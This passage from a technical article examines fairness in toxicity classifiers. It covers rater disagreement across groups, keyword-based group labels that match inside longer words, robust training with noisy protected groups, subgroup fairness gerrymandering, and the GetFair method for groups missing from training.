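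*ModelCitizens* (2025) shows that the direction of the bias depends on the group under discussion. Raters from outside the targeted group gave lower toxicity ratings than its members to content about Asian people, but higher ratings to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. Adjusting all outsiders' ratings in the same direction would therefore make some labels worse.

Carelessness doesn't explain much of the disagreement. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts whose raters had highlighted the words that justified their labels. The highlights overlapped about as much when raters chose different labels (0.59 on average) as when they chose the same one (0.57). Raters who disagreed seem to have read the posts alike but drawn the line between offensive and hateful in different places.

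Raters' demographics account for part of the difference. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that ethnicity and gender consistently contributed to polarised labels, but *Beyond Consensus* (2026) warns that a person's group doesn't reliably predict that person's labels. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that more than half report no demographic information about raters, most combine the ratings into a single label, and nine discard the posts on which raters disagreed.

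### Whose labels to use

One response is to keep the ratings of different groups separate. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, trained a model to predict how raters from group $a$ would judge a comment $x$ about group $t$. The final decision is the label $y$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_a \pi(a,t)\, f(y \mid x,a,t),$$

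where $f$ is the predicted probability of the label and the weights $\pi(a,t)$ sum to one for each target. The site chooses these weights, so it has to decide openly whose view counts. In the experiments, only the targeted group's view did.

On posts from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, the model's recall ranged from 53% for the Asian group to 70% for the Black group. A model that considered only the target had a recall of 32% for the Asian group and 61% for the Black group. The gap shrank from 29 points to 17 without any fairness constraint. A site that wants a smaller gap could add constraints measured against the targeted group's labels. The paper doesn't test this combination.

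Members of a community also disagree with each other. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, argues that dividing raters into insiders and outsiders misses these differences. Gupta's team compared training on individual ratings with training on one combined label per group. Individual ratings raised the average F1 score across groups only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.65.

If a site knows how often raters mislabel each group's comments, it can also correct the constraints. Wang, Liu and Levy replace a group's measured FPR with

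$$\epsilon_g\,\widetilde{\mathrm{recall}}_g + (1-\epsilon_g)\,\widetilde{\mathrm{FPR}}_g.$$

For the dialect comments in the table, this gives the correct figure of 26%. But when the mistakes are random, the correction can create a false gap. If the true recall is 90% and the true FPR is 5%, the measured recall is 47.5% and the formula gives an FPR of 16%.

It is safer to compute the constraints on a random sample that well-informed raters have relabelled, while still computing the loss on the much larger original dataset. The site then doesn't have to relabel everything or guess what kind of mistakes the original raters made.

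### Groups built from keywords

The group column can contain simpler mistakes. *Wiki Talk Comments Toxicity Prediction*, a Google notebook, assigns a comment to the "gender identity" group if it contains "trans", "transgender", "cis" or "nonbinary". It searches with `str.contains`, which also finds terms inside longer words, so "cis" matches "decision", "criticism" and "racist", and "trans" matches "translate" and "transfer".

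Such words are common on pages where editors discuss articles. As a result, "gender identity" is the largest of the four groups, with 5.34% of the comments compared with 4.82% for race. Most of the group's comments probably have nothing to do with gender identity, and 7.7% of them are toxic, below the overall 9.7%.

This makes the 2% cap on the group's FPR nearly meaningless. Suppose one in 20 of the group's harmless comments really concerns gender identity, and the FPR for the other 19 is 1%. The classifier could flag 21% of the harmless comments about gender identity and still meet the cap, because

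$$0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 21\% = 2\%.$$

Under the worst-case objective, which minimises the highest error rates, the irrelevant comments can keep the group's rate below the maximum, so the group has little influence on training. They also take up space in the stream of comments that the notebook uses for its constraints. If the four groups don't overlap, about 51 of every 128 comments in that stream come from "gender identity".

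Searching for whole words would fix most of this. The list would then need plurals such as "Muslims", which the current code matches by accident. A site should also read a sample of the comments in each group, since whole words can be ambiguous. In the notebook's test data, 7.6% of the comments with "straight" are toxic, compared with 55.9% of those with "gay", which suggests that many comments use "straight" to mean something other than heterosexual.

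### Training with unreliable group labels

A better search can't correct every group label. For example, Sap's team estimated dialect from the words in a tweet. Among Twitter users who had reported their race, this estimate had a correlation of only 0.21 with being African-American.

*Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) bounds how far a classifier that satisfies the constraints on the recorded groups can violate them on the true groups. The bound uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If this distance between a true group and its recorded version is at most $\gamma$, the true group exceeds its limit by at most $\gamma$. When the two versions are the same size, $\gamma$ can be set to the share of true members missing from the recorded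 group. If that share is 10%, the violation is at most ten percentage points. In the gender identity example, the distance could be as high as 0.95, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

The researchers then developed two training methods that use robust optimisation in the standard sense, with the groups as the uncertain data.

- **Distributionally robust optimisation.** The limit must hold for every distribution within $\gamma$ of the recorded group. For a cap on the FPR, this amounts to lowering the cap by $\gamma$. With a cap of 2% and a $\gamma$ of 5%, only a classifier that never flags a harmless comment would pass.
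- **Soft group assignments.** A small extra dataset with both true and recorded groups shows how often each recorded group contains members of each true group. The limit must hold for every assignment of comments to true groups that is consistent with these shares.

Suppose a recorded group has 1,000 harmless comments, of which 50 truly belong to it, and the classifier flags 15 of the 1,000. The measured FPR is 1.5%. In the worst assignment, all 15 flagged comments are among the 50 that truly belong, so the FPR for those 50 is 30%. With a $\gamma$ of 0.95, the first method would have to allow for an FPR of 96.5%. Using more information about the errors therefore makes training less conservative. At each step, the software solves a linear program to find the worst assignment, then updates the classifier's weights. The convergence proof covers only an idealised version of this algorithm.

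They tested both robust methods on the Adult data, with groups defined by race, and on 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, with groups defined by education. To add noise, they reassigned between 10% and 50% of people to a random other group. Ordinary constraints held for the recorded groups but failed by more for the true groups as the noise increased. Both robust methods met the constraints for the true groups on average at every noise level, but they had higher error rates than ordinary constraints, and the difference grew with the noise. Distributionally robust optimisation generally had the highest error rate.

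When the true groups were known, the constraints hardly affected accuracy. The error rate on the Adult data was 14.6% with constraints and 14.5% without, and on the credit data it was 18.0% in both cases. The additional errors came from not knowing the groups, so improving the group labels may be more worthwhile than robust training. The experiments used random group errors, whereas keyword errors are systematic, and neither dataset contained toxic comments.

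### Subgroups within a constrained group

Even correct labels for broad groups leave narrower groups unprotected. In Google's worst-case model, none of the four topics had an FPR or FNR above 35%, yet the FNR for comments containing "heterosexual" was 100%. That figure probably reflects a single missed toxic comment, because comments containing the word make up 0.03% of the test data and 11.1% of them are toxic. None of the comments containing "bisexual" were toxic, and the code records an FNR of zero in such cases.

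The result for "gay" is a more reliable warning because the word is much more common. Its FPR was higher than the sexuality group's overall FPR. If few comments contain more than one of the group's terms, about 28% of the group's harmless comments contain "gay" and about 46% contain "straight". Capping the group's FPR at 2% would therefore allow an FPR of up to 7% for "gay" if the classifier made no mistakes on the group's other harmless comments.

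Constraints on several broad groups can still leave error rates unequal across subgroups, even large ones. The table shows invented false positive rates (FPRs) for equal numbers of harmless comments about each of four kinds of people.

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| White | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Both | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A classifier can exactly satisfy separate constraints on race and gender even if all its wrong flags fall on comments about Black women and white men. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) names this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that later experiments found the same problem with reweighting, adversarial training and adjustments made to a classifier after training.

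Kearns's team instead requires that

$$P(g(x)=1,\,y=0)\cdot|\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FPR}_g| \le \gamma$$

for every group $g$ in a large collection, such as all combinations of identity attributes. Here $g(x)=1$ means that comment $x$ belongs to the group, and $y=0$ that it is harmless. If 80% of the comments in the table's population are harmless, each subgroup has a value of $0.20 \times 0.10 = 0.02$, so a limit of 0.01 would exclude this classifier.

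The definition allows larger deviations for smaller groups, because nobody can measure their error rates accurately. Toxic comments containing "heterosexual" make up about 0.003% of the data, so a classifier could miss all of them and still satisfy any practical limit in the version for false negatives. This stronger definition therefore wouldn't protect them either.

Checking every combination also takes a lot of computation, since 18 attributes give $2^{18}$, or 262,144, combinations. The amount of data needed grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, but the computation can grow exponentially. Finding a badly treated subgroup is provably as hard as a well-known learning problem, predicting the classifier's flags on harmless comments from the identity attributes alone. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always solve it.

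Ordinary learning methods often solve such problems well enough in practice. Kearns and colleagues use one in a two-player game, where an auditor looks for the subgroup with the largest violation and a learner adjusts the classifier in response. If the learning problem is solved perfectly, one version of the game reaches a nearly optimal mixture of classifiers in a polynomial number of steps. The team implemented a simpler version with a weaker guarantee. It approximately equalised false positive rates on American crime data for groups defined by weighted combinations of 18 attributes. Using this method for a toxicity classifier would also require reliable labels for all the attributes.

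### Groups that appear after training

New groups become targets of abuse as events and online communities change, but a constraint can cover only groups identified in the training data. *Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness* (Chen, Risius and colleagues, 2024) presents GetFair, a method designed for groups that are missing from training.

GetFair passes the numerical representation of each post through a filter meant to remove information about the group the post targets. A second network learns to predict that group from the filtered representation, while GetFair adjusts the filter to make the predictions worse. A third network generates the filter's weights from word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the group's name. This network can therefore produce a filter for a new group, and training encourages similar filters for groups whose names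 have similar meanings.

The team tested GetFair by leaving two groups out of training. The table gives results on Jigsaw's comments, including the average difference between the left-out groups' error rates and the overall rate.

| Groups left out | F1 | Best F1 of five other methods | FNR distance | FPR distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims, white people | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.9 points | 0.3 points |
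| Women, Black people | 0.77 | 0.62 | 5.7 points | 0.1 points |

If few comments mention both groups, the difference between their rates is twice the average distance, so the FNRs for women and Black people would be about 11 points apart. Every test comment mentions at least one new group, so the measure mainly compares the two new groups. A classifier that did equally badly on both would appear perfectly fair, even if it did much better on familiar groups.

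GetFair also requires a label for the group each comment targets, and its experiments used human labels. Detecting the target automatically can reduce performance, as in Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease's experiments, where the average F1 score fell from 0.65 to 0.59. For a newly coined group name, someone also has to describe the group in words that already have embeddings. With constrained training, a site would have to label comments about the new group and retrain the classifier.
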